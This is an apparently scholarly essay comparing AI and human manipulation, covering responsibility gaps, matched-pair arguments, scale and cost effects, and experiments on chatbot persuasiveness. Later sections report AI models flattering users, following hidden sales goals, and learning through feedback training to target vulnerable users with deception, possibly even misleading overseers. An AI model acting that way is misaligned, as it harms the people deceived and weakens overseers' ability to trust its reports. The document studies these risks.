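Suppose Maya meets her instructor in the street and learns that nobody had asked about her. If Paul wrote the message, she can be angry with him, and he can apologise or lose his job. If the chatbot wrote it, she can still blame the owner, who told it to lie.

Suppose instead that the owner never asked for lies. He bought a chatbot and told it only to reduce cancellations, but it had learned in training that inventing classmates works. He didn't know this, and the developer says it could not have foreseen it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias named this problem the responsibility gap, arguing that we cannot fairly hold the makers or operators of a learning machine responsible for behaviour they could neither predict nor control.

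Blaming people for carelessness can narrow the gap. According to Cardiff University's summary of *Manipulative Machines*, the algorithm itself is the manipulator, but companies have a duty to take appropriate precautions before they release it. The developer in Maya's story could have tested its chatbot on people who wanted to cancel. A gap remains only if the developer took every reasonable precaution and the chatbot lied anyway.

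Human organisations can also manipulate people without anyone intending to. A misleading sales script may come out of a dozen meetings in which nobody proposed to mislead anyone. In a chapter that Jongepier and Klenk describe, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt compare manipulation by systems that maximise engagement to collective action, because no individual's intentions explain it.

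Even where the gap is real, it doesn't clearly make the manipulation worse. If a human fraudster is never caught, his victim has nobody to confront and doesn't get an apology or her money back, but the fraud itself was no worse than if the police had arrested him the next day. Those losses can be a good reason to decide in advance who must answer for a chatbot's conduct, whether or not its lies are worse than Paul's.

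Jongepier and Klenk add that people manipulated by another person usually know who did it, and roughly whether anger or disappointment is the right response. Iago is bad and cunning, but we can understand his cunning and judge him once Emilia has exposed him. With personalised search results or YouTube videos, people often don't know that anything has happened, and if they find out, they tend to feel confused, powerless or simply tired of scandals. Jongepier and Klenk accept that human manipulation can be just as awful, or more so.

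This applies better to a feed than to the gym's chatbot, because Maya can scroll back and find the sentence that fooled her, which Othello could not do. She may still be unsure how to feel about its source. Being unable to make sense of what happened is arguably a separate harm, but it comes after the manipulation, and victims of anonymous human fraud suffer it too.

### What Maya thinks she is talking to

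The second premise, that the damage is the same, seems to be built into the example, but the two versions are hard to match fully. If Maya assumes that a person wrote the reply, she is right in Paul's version and wrong in the chatbot's. To be right in both, she would have to believe that a person wrote one reply and a chatbot wrote the other. So the versions can match in what she believes about the author or in whether she is right, but not in both, unless she never thinks about who wrote the reply.

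People may be entitled to know when they are dealing with a machine. Maya might reasonably give less weight to "let everyone down" if she knew that the sender had never met her classmates. If the gym lets her think that she is writing to a person, it also deceives her about who is sending the messages. Paul could deceive her similarly by posing as a member of the Tuesday class, so false identity is not unique to machines. The gym could end that deception by labelling the chatbot, but the lie about her classmates would remain.

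The same message can also be honest from one sender and dishonest from another. Suppose the reply had added, "I nearly gave up myself last winter." Paul might be telling the truth, but the chatbot could not be. Someone who thinks the two cases are equally bad can stipulate that Paul never thought of giving up, so that both messages contain the same lie. That is fair, but messages that rely on the sender's own life are sometimes honest from a person and never honest from a chatbot.

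### How far one pair can take the argument

The best-known matched pair in ethics comes from *Active and Passive Euthanasia* (1975), where James Rachels asks whether killing is in itself worse than letting someone die. Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he enters the bathroom the boy slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones stands by, ready to push the boy's head under if necessary, and watches him drown. Rachels thinks that Jones is no better than Smith. He argues that if letting someone die were in itself less bad, "I only let him die" would be at least a partial defence, but it is no defence at all. He concludes that the bare difference between killing and letting die doesn't matter morally, even when a doctor makes the decision.

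In *The additive fallacy* (1988), Shelly Kagan objects to the last step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, he argues that it assumes that if a factor matters anywhere, it must make a difference in every pair of cases where it alone varies. That would follow if the moral status of an act were a sum to which each factor contributes separately. But factors may interact, and the encyclopedia gives multiplication as an example of a possible alternative to addition.

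Invented numbers show how this affects the parity argument. Suppose the wrong a message does is *D* × (1 + *M* × *F*), where *D* is the damage it does, *M* is 1 if a machine sends it and 0 if a person does, and *F* is 1 if the sender fakes friendship and 0 otherwise. Suppose also that the damage is 10. If neither sender fakes friendship, the wrong is 10 for both Paul and the chatbot. If both do, it is still 10 for Paul but 20 for the chatbot. In this example, someone who compared only the cases without fake friendship would wrongly conclude that machines never make a difference. Whether a machine's fake friendship really is worse than a person's is open to dispute, but those cases can't settle it.

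Campbell Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, thinks the trouble comes from a crude notion of adding. If the value of two facts together always equalled the sum of their separate values, a fact combined with itself would be worth twice its own value, so everything would have to be worth nothing. Brown defines a more careful version that counts no shared part twice. On this version, happiness can be good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one, as Kant thought, so the same change can matter differently depending on what else is present. Defending the idea that values add up in this sense therefore doesn't justify generalizing from Maya's case to all others.

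Different pairs of cases can also prompt conflicting intuitions. Scott Hill, in *Error Theories and Bare-Difference Methodology*, points to pairs in which killing seems worse than letting die, and infers that at least one of the two conflicting intuitions must be mistaken. Anyone who relies on one must then explain why the other misleads people. The same applies to chatbots. The chatbot's message may feel creepier than Paul's only because it is unfamiliar, and the two may feel the same because people picture the chatbot as a person like Paul.

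The parity argument can still refute the view that manipulation is always worse when a machine does it, because one counterexample is enough. If only the owner's disrespect and the damage to Maya matter in the gym case, the chatbot's involvement makes the manipulation no worse. But a machine's involvement might make it worse in other cases.

Rachels separates the question of whether killing is in itself worse than letting die from the question of whether most actual killings are worse than most actual cases of letting die. He answers no to the first and yes to the second, because murderers usually have worse motives than doctors. Rules and research budgets have to deal with actual cases. Machine manipulation could be no worse in itself and still be worse, or better, in most actual cases, depending on what usually accompanies it. The matched pair leaves out those accompanying factors, such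 as scale. It also assumes that Paul obeys. A real employee might have refused to invent the worried classmates, and so might a real chatbot, so we need evidence about how often each refuses.

Christian Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than we ordinarily apply to people. Someone could accept this and still accept parity. Similarly, many countries require lorry drivers, but not private motorists, to record their hours, although falling asleep at the wheel is equally wrong for both.

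Two equally wrong acts of manipulation can also need different remedies. If Paul lied to Maya, the gym can dismiss him and train his successor. If the chatbot lied to her, an investigator can read its instructions, run the same conversation again with another customer's details, and check whether the lie disappears when the instructions change.

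## When a difference of degree justifies separate treatment

The argument's third claim is that AI manipulation differs from human manipulation in a way that affects how to respond. Most of the differences people cite are differences of degree: a chatbot costs less than a salesman, answers faster and can work at any hour. A sceptic can reply that more of the same thing doesn't need separate treatment, and this is often right. If burglaries double, a town needs more police officers, not a new burglary law. But some arrangements work only while numbers stay small. A farm can sell eggs from an honesty box because few strangers pass. The same box would fail within a morning at a railway station, although each theft would be as petty as before.

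### Factors that make manipulation worse

Jongepier and Klenk discuss four *aggravating factors*, their term for features that sometimes or typically make manipulation more effective, more harmful, more wrong, or harder to avoid or contest.

*Personalisation* means adapting what people see to their tastes, personality or past behaviour. Advice has more effect when it fits the person, and a manipulator who knows someone's fears can exploit them. The closest human parallel is a friend or partner. In gaslighting, the manipulator uses his close knowledge of someone to get her to stop taking her own judgment seriously. Manipulation doesn't require personalisation, since propaganda has often moved large crowds with a single message. Companies that sell it also exaggerate its power. In 2016 Alexander Nix, then head of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, boasted of a model of every adult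 in the United States, but researchers have found the effects of such profiling hard to measure and sometimes questionable. How much personalisation adds to a chatbot's influence has to be tested by experiment.

*Opacity* means that people can't see how something is trying to influence them. Seeing how the influence works can stop it, just as a conjuring trick stops working on someone who knows how it is done. Humans can be opaque too, as when a financial adviser doesn't mention his commission. Disclosure may not be enough, because a runner can know that her smartwatch is designed to steer her and still not have this in mind while she is trying to beat her record.

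People fail to reconsider partly because of *flow*, the smoothness of a product that leaves no natural pause for doing so. A casino without clocks has a similar effect, and so does a salesman who keeps talking until the customer signs. Some researchers have studied adding friction so that people have a moment to ask whether they really want another video.

The last of the four factors is *lack of user control*. People usually can't change what a recommendation system assumes about them, and have to accept the product as it is or do without it. Residents of a company town whose employer owns the only shop are in a similar position. Lack of control can occasionally protect people, because a profile that nobody can correct is often wrong and therefore a poor guide to their weaknesses. But Jongepier and Klenk think it more often exposes people to the same influence repeatedly until it works.

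A product can have all four features without manipulating anyone. A care robot may look after people better because it moves smoothly and has something like eyes. Jongepier and Klenk would therefore also look at who runs the product and why. They worry less about high flow and opacity in a non-profit app that teaches women about their menstrual cycles than in a product run by a firm like Cambridge Analytica.

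Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that generative AI, meaning software that writes or talks, aggravates existing worries because it automates effective influence at scale. People who are rewarded for influence that works, as in marketing and politics, have a strong incentive to replace honest persuasion with something more effective.

One new factor is the low cost of a conversation. A leaflet is cheap but can't answer questions, while a call-centre worker can answer them but needs wages. A chatbot can answer them for closer to the price of a leaflet. Another factor is speed, since a chatbot can meet every doubt with a fresh argument within seconds, before the listener has checked the previous one. Experiments are needed to show how much this speed contributes. A chatbot is also always available, whereas even a devoted friend sometimes isn't. Someone who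 can't sleep at three in the morning may have nobody else to talk to, and tired, lonely people are probably easier to sway.

One model can also talk to millions of people, like a broadcaster or a company that gives all its salesmen the same script. Outsiders usually don't see these conversations, just as they don't see a door-to-door salesman's pitch in a customer's kitchen.

Each of these factors has a human parallel, but the combination is harder for humans to match. A chatbot can reach millions of people, as a broadcaster does, while telling each of them something different in private, as a doorstep seller does. A broadcaster's critics hear the same programme as its fans, and a doorstep seller can visit only so many houses.

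### The law of the horse

Lawyers had the same kind of argument when the internet was new. Easterbrook's *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996) is the best-known case against treating the internet separately. Easterbrook, an American federal judge, recalled a law-school dean who was proud that his university offered no course in "The Law of the Horse". Many court cases concern horses, including their sale, racing, veterinary care and kicks. But a student would understand the law of injuries better by studying the general rules and applying them to horses, among other things, than by reading every case about kicks. Easterbrook thought lawyers should likewise work out a sound law of intellectual property and then apply it to computer networks.

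He accepted that networks made copying cheaper, as the printing press and the photocopier had. Cheaper copying might tempt more people to break the law, which would be a reason to hire more prosecutors, but he argued that "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance." He also thought that lawyers' predictions about new technology were likely to be false, so rules tailored to it would soon be out of date.

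A sceptic about AI manipulation can make almost the same argument, that fraud is already illegal and that if chatbots make it cheaper, the police need a bigger budget.

In *The Law of the Horse*, Lessig (1999) replied that some general rules work only because of facts about the physical world that the rules don't mention. Many places forbid shops to sell pornography to children. The rule works fairly well because a shopkeeper can usually tell that a customer is a child, even one in disguise. On the internet of 1999, a website could not tell a child's request from an adult's, so the same rule was much less effective, although the reason for it had not changed. In Lessig's other example, a shop guard writes down your name and an employee follows you, timing how long you look at each shelf. You would notice and could shop elsewhere, but an online shop can record the same information without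 your noticing.

Lessig's discussion of spam bears directly on Easterbrook's remark about costs. In 1999 a list of ten million email addresses cost about $100, so a sender could profit even if almost nobody replied. Spam had become a problem only because costs had fallen, which is a difference of degree. Lessig proposed a law to make it more expensive, for example by treating it as trespass or requiring senders to label it.

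Both men seem right about different cases. Easterbrook's advice is sound when lower costs lead to more offences of a kind that the police already know how to pursue. It fails when the expense itself was the safeguard. Postage limited how many letters a stranger could afford to send. Email removed that limit, and extra prosecutors could not replace it because sending the emails broke no rule.

### Are the problems new?

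Philosophers of computing argued over whether computers raise moral problems of their own. Moor argued in *What Is Computer Ethics?* (1985) that computers give people new choices, often without an adequate policy to guide them. He called this gap a "policy vacuum". Stealing a computer from an office leaves no such gap, because it is ordinary burglary. Moor contrasted this with a bank programmer who diverted the fractions of a cent left over from rounding interest payments into his own account. That was ordinary stealing too, but it was so hard to see that banks needed a policy for detecting it.

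Maner (1996), in *The Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology*, argued that some ethical issues would not exist if nobody had invented computers, citing the lack of satisfactory analogies with anything else. In a later version of the paper, *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, he wrote that he no longer thought problems "merely aggravated by computer technology deserve special status". If he is right, AI manipulation does not deserve special status merely because AI makes an existing problem worse.

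One of Maner's examples is close to Moor's. A programmer takes half a cent a month from each of 100,000 bank accounts and makes $6,000 a year. Maner suggests this is a new kind of stealing, because no victim loses anything that matters to them. But the programmer has still taken $6,000 of other people's money, and a shop assistant who short-changed thousands of customers by a penny would do much the same. Moor's description seems better. The wrong is old, but people no longer notice the loss, which is how it was usually caught.

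The philosopher Herman Tavani thinks it is a fallacy to assume that a technology with unique features must raise unique ethical issues, according to teaching notes from WelTec, a New Zealand polytechnic. Perhaps only a computer can hold a million conversations at once, but the wrong done in each could be an ordinary lie. *Foundational issues in information ethics* sets out the strongest version of the uniqueness claim, that some acts involving computers have ethical qualities that no other act has. An advocate of separate attention for AI manipulation doesn't need to prove a claim that strong.

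Johnson takes a middle position in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues*, where she regards these problems as new species of familiar ones. She argues that existing moral norms "presupposed a world instrumented in a different way". A company could always have filmed its staff all day and kept a record of every sale, but this was costly and difficult until computers made it effortless. Similarly, it takes effort to record a conversation, whereas an email normally remains unless somebody deletes it.

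Johnson's view fits AI manipulation best because it makes the practical question which assumptions the old norms depended on. It also allows that a particular norm may have depended on no relevant assumption and still work. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks manipulation may "gain a new quality" when people use AI for it, but he also warns that people who work in ethics and policy tend to overestimate new threats and underestimate how far existing regulation reaches. One way to guard against that tendency is to require anyone who claims a relevant difference to name the safeguard it defeats.

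Based on these debates, a difference of degree justifies separate treatment if it removes a limit that an existing safeguard relied on, makes many failures happen together, or changes who can be held accountable.

### A fraud crew without a payroll

Removing a limit can matter even when the machine is no better at manipulating people than humans are. In an invented example, ten fraudsters talk people into fake investments. Each conversation takes two hours of work at £10 an hour, so it costs £20, and one in a hundred succeeds. A rival gang uses a chatbot that succeeds just as often but costs 20p per conversation. If each gang spends £200,000 a year, the first has 10,000 conversations and succeeds in 100 of them, while the second has a million and succeeds in 10,000.

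| | Crew | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one conversation | £20 | £0.20 |
| Conversations a year | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Success rate | 1% | 1% |
| Victims a year | 100 | 10,000 |
| Cost of finding one victim | £2,000 | £20 |
| Average loss per victim | £3,000 | £300 |
| Total stolen | £300,000 | £3,000,000 |

The chatbot finds a hundred times as many victims. Easterbrook would have a point that this calls only for more police if the victims were the same sort of people, but the chatbot also targets poorer ones. The crew spends £2,000 to find each victim, so it loses money on anyone who has less than that to steal. Its wage bill protected poorer people, although nobody designed it to. The chatbot makes a profit from anyone who has more than £20.

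Suppose also that the police investigate only losses above £1,000. They would investigate most of the crew's cases but few of the chatbot's, as in the half-cent theft. That threshold made sense when fraud took a lot of labour, because small frauds were rarely worth committing.

A measure can also affect the two gangs very differently. Suppose telephone and messaging companies could add £4.80 to the cost of each conversation a stranger starts. The crew's cost of finding a victim would rise from £2,000 to £2,480, which would hardly change its business. The chatbot's would rise from £20 to £500, so people with only a few hundred pounds would be safe from it again. Nobody would propose this charge to deal with the crew, so in this case the difference of degree justifies a separate measure.

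The example assumes that a million people would be willing to talk to the chatbot, which is optimistic because attention is limited. The gang also needs accounts to receive the stolen money, and if banks are good at spotting them, 10,000 victims may be too many for the gang to handle. The same check would also catch the crew, so the best response would then be a general measure. Cheaper conversations matter only if the fraud has no other expensive step, or if the remaining steps are poorly guarded.

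### Failures that come together

The gym whose chatbot invented worried classmates illustrates the second test. Imagine 1,000 gyms where employees write the replies to customers who want to cancel. Each year, each gym has a 1% chance that its employees lie to these customers, independently of the other gyms. On average ten gyms lie in a year, and very rarely more than twenty. Now suppose that all 1,000 buy the same chatbot, and that each year there is a 1% chance that an update makes it lie. The average is still ten gyms a year, but now all 1,000 lie in one year out of 100 and none lie in the rest.

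The two situations are equally bad on average, but a consumer agency that can handle twenty cases a year copes with the first and is overwhelmed in the second. Customers in the first situation can warn each other and move to an honest gym, but the second has no honest gyms. Using different suppliers may help less than hoped, since fourteen of the fifteen models in the used-car experiment followed a hidden sales goal.

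Something similar may have happened in the stock market. Maner describes a fall in American share prices in September 1986 that many analysts thought computers had accelerated, though not started. The trading programs all searched for the same small price differences, so they tended to trade at the same moment. Anyone could have done the calculations on paper, but not before the opportunity had gone.

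Shared failures are also easier to fix, since one correction repairs all 1,000 gyms, whereas a thousand employees would need retraining one at a time. This suggests that separate treatment would do most good in testing updates before release, because a test can catch a failure that would otherwise reach 1,000 gyms at once. There is no comparable moment at which to test a thousand employees. If each gym instead wrote its own instructions and the lies came from those, the failures would be scattered again and this reason for separate treatment would mostly disappear.

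### Who has to answer for it

A company that wants its sales staff to deceive people needs them to cooperate, and any of them may refuse, complain to a regulator or testify in court. A sales office of a hundred people has a hundred possible witnesses. If a chatbot does the deceiving, the only witness may be the person who wrote its instructions. A model may also refuse, but the company can try another without anyone outside finding out.

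An employer is usually responsible for what its salespeople tell customers. When a chatbot deceives a customer, the shop and the developer can each blame the other, and the customer can't easily tell which is responsible.

On the other hand, a chatbot's conversations are usually recorded, so an investigator who can read them could learn much more than they could about a dishonest salesman's pitch. But the company normally holds those records, so much depends on whether outsiders have a right to see them. If they do, it could be easier to hold people to account for a chatbot's manipulation than for a salesman's.

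### Manipulation that nobody ordered

The strongest candidate for a difference in kind is manipulation that a system learns without anyone wanting it to. This can happen through reinforcement learning, a training method that scores a system's replies and makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Some developers include user ratings, such as a thumbs-up, in the score. Users may give a thumbs-up because a reply is useful or because it tells them what they hoped to hear. The rating is the same in both cases, so training strengthens both habits.

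In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models with feedback from simulated users in settings meant to resemble practical uses. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with everyone else. The researchers also tried further safety training and having another model filter out bad replies during training. These remedies helped in some settings but backfired in others, sometimes by producing subtler manipulation.

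Given the 2% result, ordinary spot checks could often miss manipulation. If a chatbot manipulates all the vulnerable users and nobody else, an inspector who reads 50 conversations chosen at random has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing no vulnerable users and finding nothing wrong. A salesman who cheats only confused customers is also hard to catch, but he serves far fewer people, whereas a chatbot with a million users would manipulate 20,000 of them.

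The users in that experiment were simulated, and the models are now old. But in April 2025 a milder version of the problem appeared in a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company later said the update included a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The experiments by El and Zou, in which competition for simulated audiences made models more deceptive, suggest that other kinds of reward can have similar effects. Such behavior isn't inevitable, since the 2026 comparison of models under conflicting incentives found that one deceived readily without instructions and another much less so.

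Human organisations can also produce manipulation that nobody intended, and a salesman can drift into it by repeating the lines that worked and forgetting the rest. But he can notice what he is doing and stop, and his manager can ask him about it. It is doubtful that a chatbot can notice what it is doing, and asking it may just produce another reply of the sort that users like.

Whether the manipulator is a human or an AI system may not matter to the person manipulated. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) argues that we should ask what it takes to be manipulated as well as what it takes to manipulate. He holds that someone's behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it in the right way, and that technology can cause an injustice whether or not it has intentions. If Iago turned out to be a cyborg, Othello's false belief about his wife would be just as manipulated.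 On this view, the man whose chatbot praised his hopeless business plan may have been manipulated in the same sense as the victim of a human flatterer. A critic could reply that bad advice from a badly trained machine is a misfortune and not an injustice, unless somebody owed the man better advice.

When an AI system manipulates people without anyone having ordered it to, the case for separate treatment doesn't depend on whether this is a different kind of wrong from human manipulation. There is no guilty intention to pursue, so the more useful rules would cover what developers may reward in training or must test for before release. Such rules would have no close equivalent for human salesmen, so this manipulation passes the accountability test. The same sort of training might also teach a system to mislead its overseers, and the reports that all the other safeguards depend on could then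 become unreliable.

Developers will also find it harder to say that they did not foresee the problem. The first company to train a chatbot on its users' approval might fairly have claimed that the flattery was a surprise. After the results of 2024 and the withdrawn update of 2025, a company that does the same without checking for flattery is more like a manufacturer that keeps selling a heater after learning that it catches fire, a kind of case the law has long dealt with.

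## How AI compares with human persuaders in experiments

The two hypothetical fraud gangs persuaded people equally often, so the chatbot's only advantage was its lower price. Only experiments with a human baseline can show whether a real chatbot would also be more persuasive than a person in the same conversation. Until recently, most such experiments found little difference.

Huang and Wang pooled 121 randomised experiments with about 54,000 participants. According to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, they found AI and human persuaders about equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour, with AI somewhat worse at changing intentions. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) covered only studies that directly compared language models with people, seven in all, with 17,422 participants. The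 average difference in persuasiveness was 0.02 standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

That average mixes very different experiments. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message, most of them by versions of GPT-3, and the search for studies ended in May 2025. When Hölbling and colleagues accounted for model, topic and format together, conversations did much better than single messages. But they estimated six parameters from twelve results, and they warn that the pattern may be due to the small sample. The meta-analysis is decent evidence that single messages written by older models were about as persuasive as those written by people, but much weaker evidence about 2026 chatbots that hold conversations.

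### Paid experts against chatbots

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report a much more demanding comparison. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 typed conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded, and registered their analysis plans before collecting data. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. Software then paired each of them at random with a human or an AI persuader, such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, without telling them which. They typically talked for 14 minutes and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Effects are in percentage points, so an effect of 5 means that the conversation left people 5 points closer to the persuader's side than the neutral chat did.

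Critics often objected that the humans in earlier comparisons had no reason to try. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited four groups of persuaders and gave most of them good reasons to try.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | £24 an hour, about £8 more per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
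| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice of the issues, prizes up to £1,000 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 more per conversation, eight paid hours of research, prizes up to £1,000 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also chose the ten issues. Skill and preparation clearly helped, since the debaters had nearly twice the effect of the laypeople, but the AI was more persuasive than every group. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two experiments. The most persuasive person was a debater with an effect of 9.9 points, compared with about 14 for the AI.

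The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. The researchers hired 18 canvassers from Appco, a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Each participant talked to a canvasser or to Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p, more than three times as much. So the AI's advantage extended from stated opinions to behavior, though giving away part of a £1 bonus is very different from handing over savings.

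When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, most of the effect on attitudes had faded. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the conversation.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to, and that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. The experiments also cover only typed conversation, where a canvasser can't use tone of voice or facial expressions.

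### Advertisements as the baseline

Campaigns can't send a debating champion to every voter and instead do a lot of advertising, so an advertisement is a sensible baseline when they decide how to spend their money.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. When the issue was whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees that state residents pay, a campaign video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points and a chatbot raised it by about 20. These are changes in the share of people in favour, so they can't be compared with shifts on a 0 to 100 scale. The gap was wider on the minimum wage, with 5.9 points for the advertisement and 13.6 for the chatbot. But a technical fault had left the video blank, so Chen and colleagues took the advertisement's effect from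 their earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the two groups.

The videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds and weren't interactive, while the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words over seven turns. This makes the comparison unfair to humans as a test of whether a machine argues better than a person, though a campaign might reasonably care only about the total effect.

Lin and colleagues made a similar comparison with voters in a 2025 paper in *Nature*. According to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained a month later. Science in Poland reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by 3.9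 points and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters by 2.3, and that these effects are about four times those of advertisements in 2016 and 2020. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that a couple of points is "not a huge effect", though bigger than he would expect from advertisements. Chen and colleagues object that the advertising figures come from different experiments with different people, so "four times" is only a rough estimate.

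### Speed and volume

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of closing the gap between the debaters and the AI. One was to train the debaters. Forty-three of them came back for eight hours with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their old conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about half as many factual claims again, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. The AI still led the coached debaters by 4.1 points. Before coaching, its lead within the same experiment had been 6.0. (The 4.6 in the table comes from pooling three experiments.)

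The coached debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. In one condition, the researchers made the AI roughly match the debaters' reply length and delay, and its lead over them disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way.

This is the most informative result in the literature on why AI persuades better than humans, because the researchers randomly assigned people to the fast or the slow AI and kept everything else about the models the same. If the models had a persuasive skill that humans lack, it should have survived the slowing, but there was no sign of it. The experiment can't separate the effects of length and speed, since both changed together. The slowed AI still matched the best human group in the study, and its effect was roughly twice that of ordinary laypeople.

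The set-up may also have handicapped the humans. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders could not type while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker with a file of prepared paragraphs would be faster. The size of that speed gain matters for the third claim, that AI manipulation differs from human manipulation in a way that affects how to respond. If writing speed is what limited human persuaders, some of them could already overcome that limit with prepared text.

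Hackenburg and colleagues think speed makes the AI more persuasive by letting it fit in more facts. The AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for this number, the researchers detected no remaining difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI.

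However, nobody randomly assigned the number of claims, and one detail fits the explanation badly. The coached debaters' gain of about 1.6 claims was a 54% increase, which implies that they made only four or five claims per conversation. The slowed AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Extra claims may count for less once someone has heard a few, or good debaters may have some other strength that makes up for making fewer.

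The earlier experiments in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), had no human persuaders, but they show what makes one chatbot more persuasive than another. Nearly 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. *Post-training*, the further training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points.

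The researchers also post-trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one the second model rated most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of freely downloadable models by 2.3 points, from 7.3, but helped the leading commercial models much less. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop was about as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, so people may not need a leading company's best model to build a persuasive chatbot.

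The AI's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. Asking it simply to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points, while telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence produced 10.6. Moral reframing, which recasts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, was less effective than the simple request. In the Canadian part of Lin and colleagues' work, the effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the chatbot from using facts.

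Chen and colleagues got different results with the same instruction to stick to facts, which helped Claude and Grok but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 percentage points to 11.0. In their transcripts, changes of opinion were strongly associated with calls to action, such as a suggestion to sign a petition, but had no clear association with heavy use of sources and numbers. GPT-5 made many calls to action when it had only the plain instruction, so the instruction to stick to facts may have replaced a tactic that was working. These are associations, though, and the AI may make more calls to action to people who are already changing their minds. The evidence that the AI's lead depends on its speed and volume is still much better than the evidence that the extra volume persuades by supplying more facts.

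### Personalisation

The experiments provide only weak evidence that personalisation makes persuasion more effective, although Cambridge Analytica advertised it and it is probably the factor that worries people most.

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalising a chatbot's messages. They gave the chatbot the person's opinion and the reasons for it, trained models on conversations labelled with details such as age and political party, and used the same details to choose among draft replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point.

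Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, had GPT-4 argue with about 3,700 Americans about immigration or about teachers' politics in the classroom. Some people read a generic message and others read one tailored to their traits and beliefs. Both moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message was not clearly better. The study could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 to 2 points, so it would have missed a gain of 0.43 points. The two sets of results are compatible, and both suggest that tailoring has a small effect.

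Argyle and colleagues found a six-turn conversation no more persuasive than a single message, but the 2025 experiments found conversations 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The larger 2025 experiments used newer models and typically longer exchanges, which may explain the difference.

Other researchers have found significant gains from tailoring, and Argyle and colleagues cite some of this work. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) notes that most scholars accept that tailoring works. It also gives the main reason for doubt, which is that tailoring can help only if people respond differently to the same message. If a striking figure about hospital waiting times persuades a young socialist and an elderly conservative about equally, the persuader gains nothing from knowing which of them is reading.

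A small average could also hide a large effect on a few people. Suppose that personalisation moves 2% of people by an extra 20 points and does nothing to the rest. The average gain is 0.4 points, almost exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues found. That effect would be negligible for an election campaign but very useful to a fraudster, and it is worth taking seriously because models have learned to pick out the vulnerable 2% of simulated users. The experiments were about policy opinions and mostly used the sort of personal details found on a survey form, so they don't show what a chatbot could do with months of someone's private conversations.

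### Persuasion that is not yet manipulation

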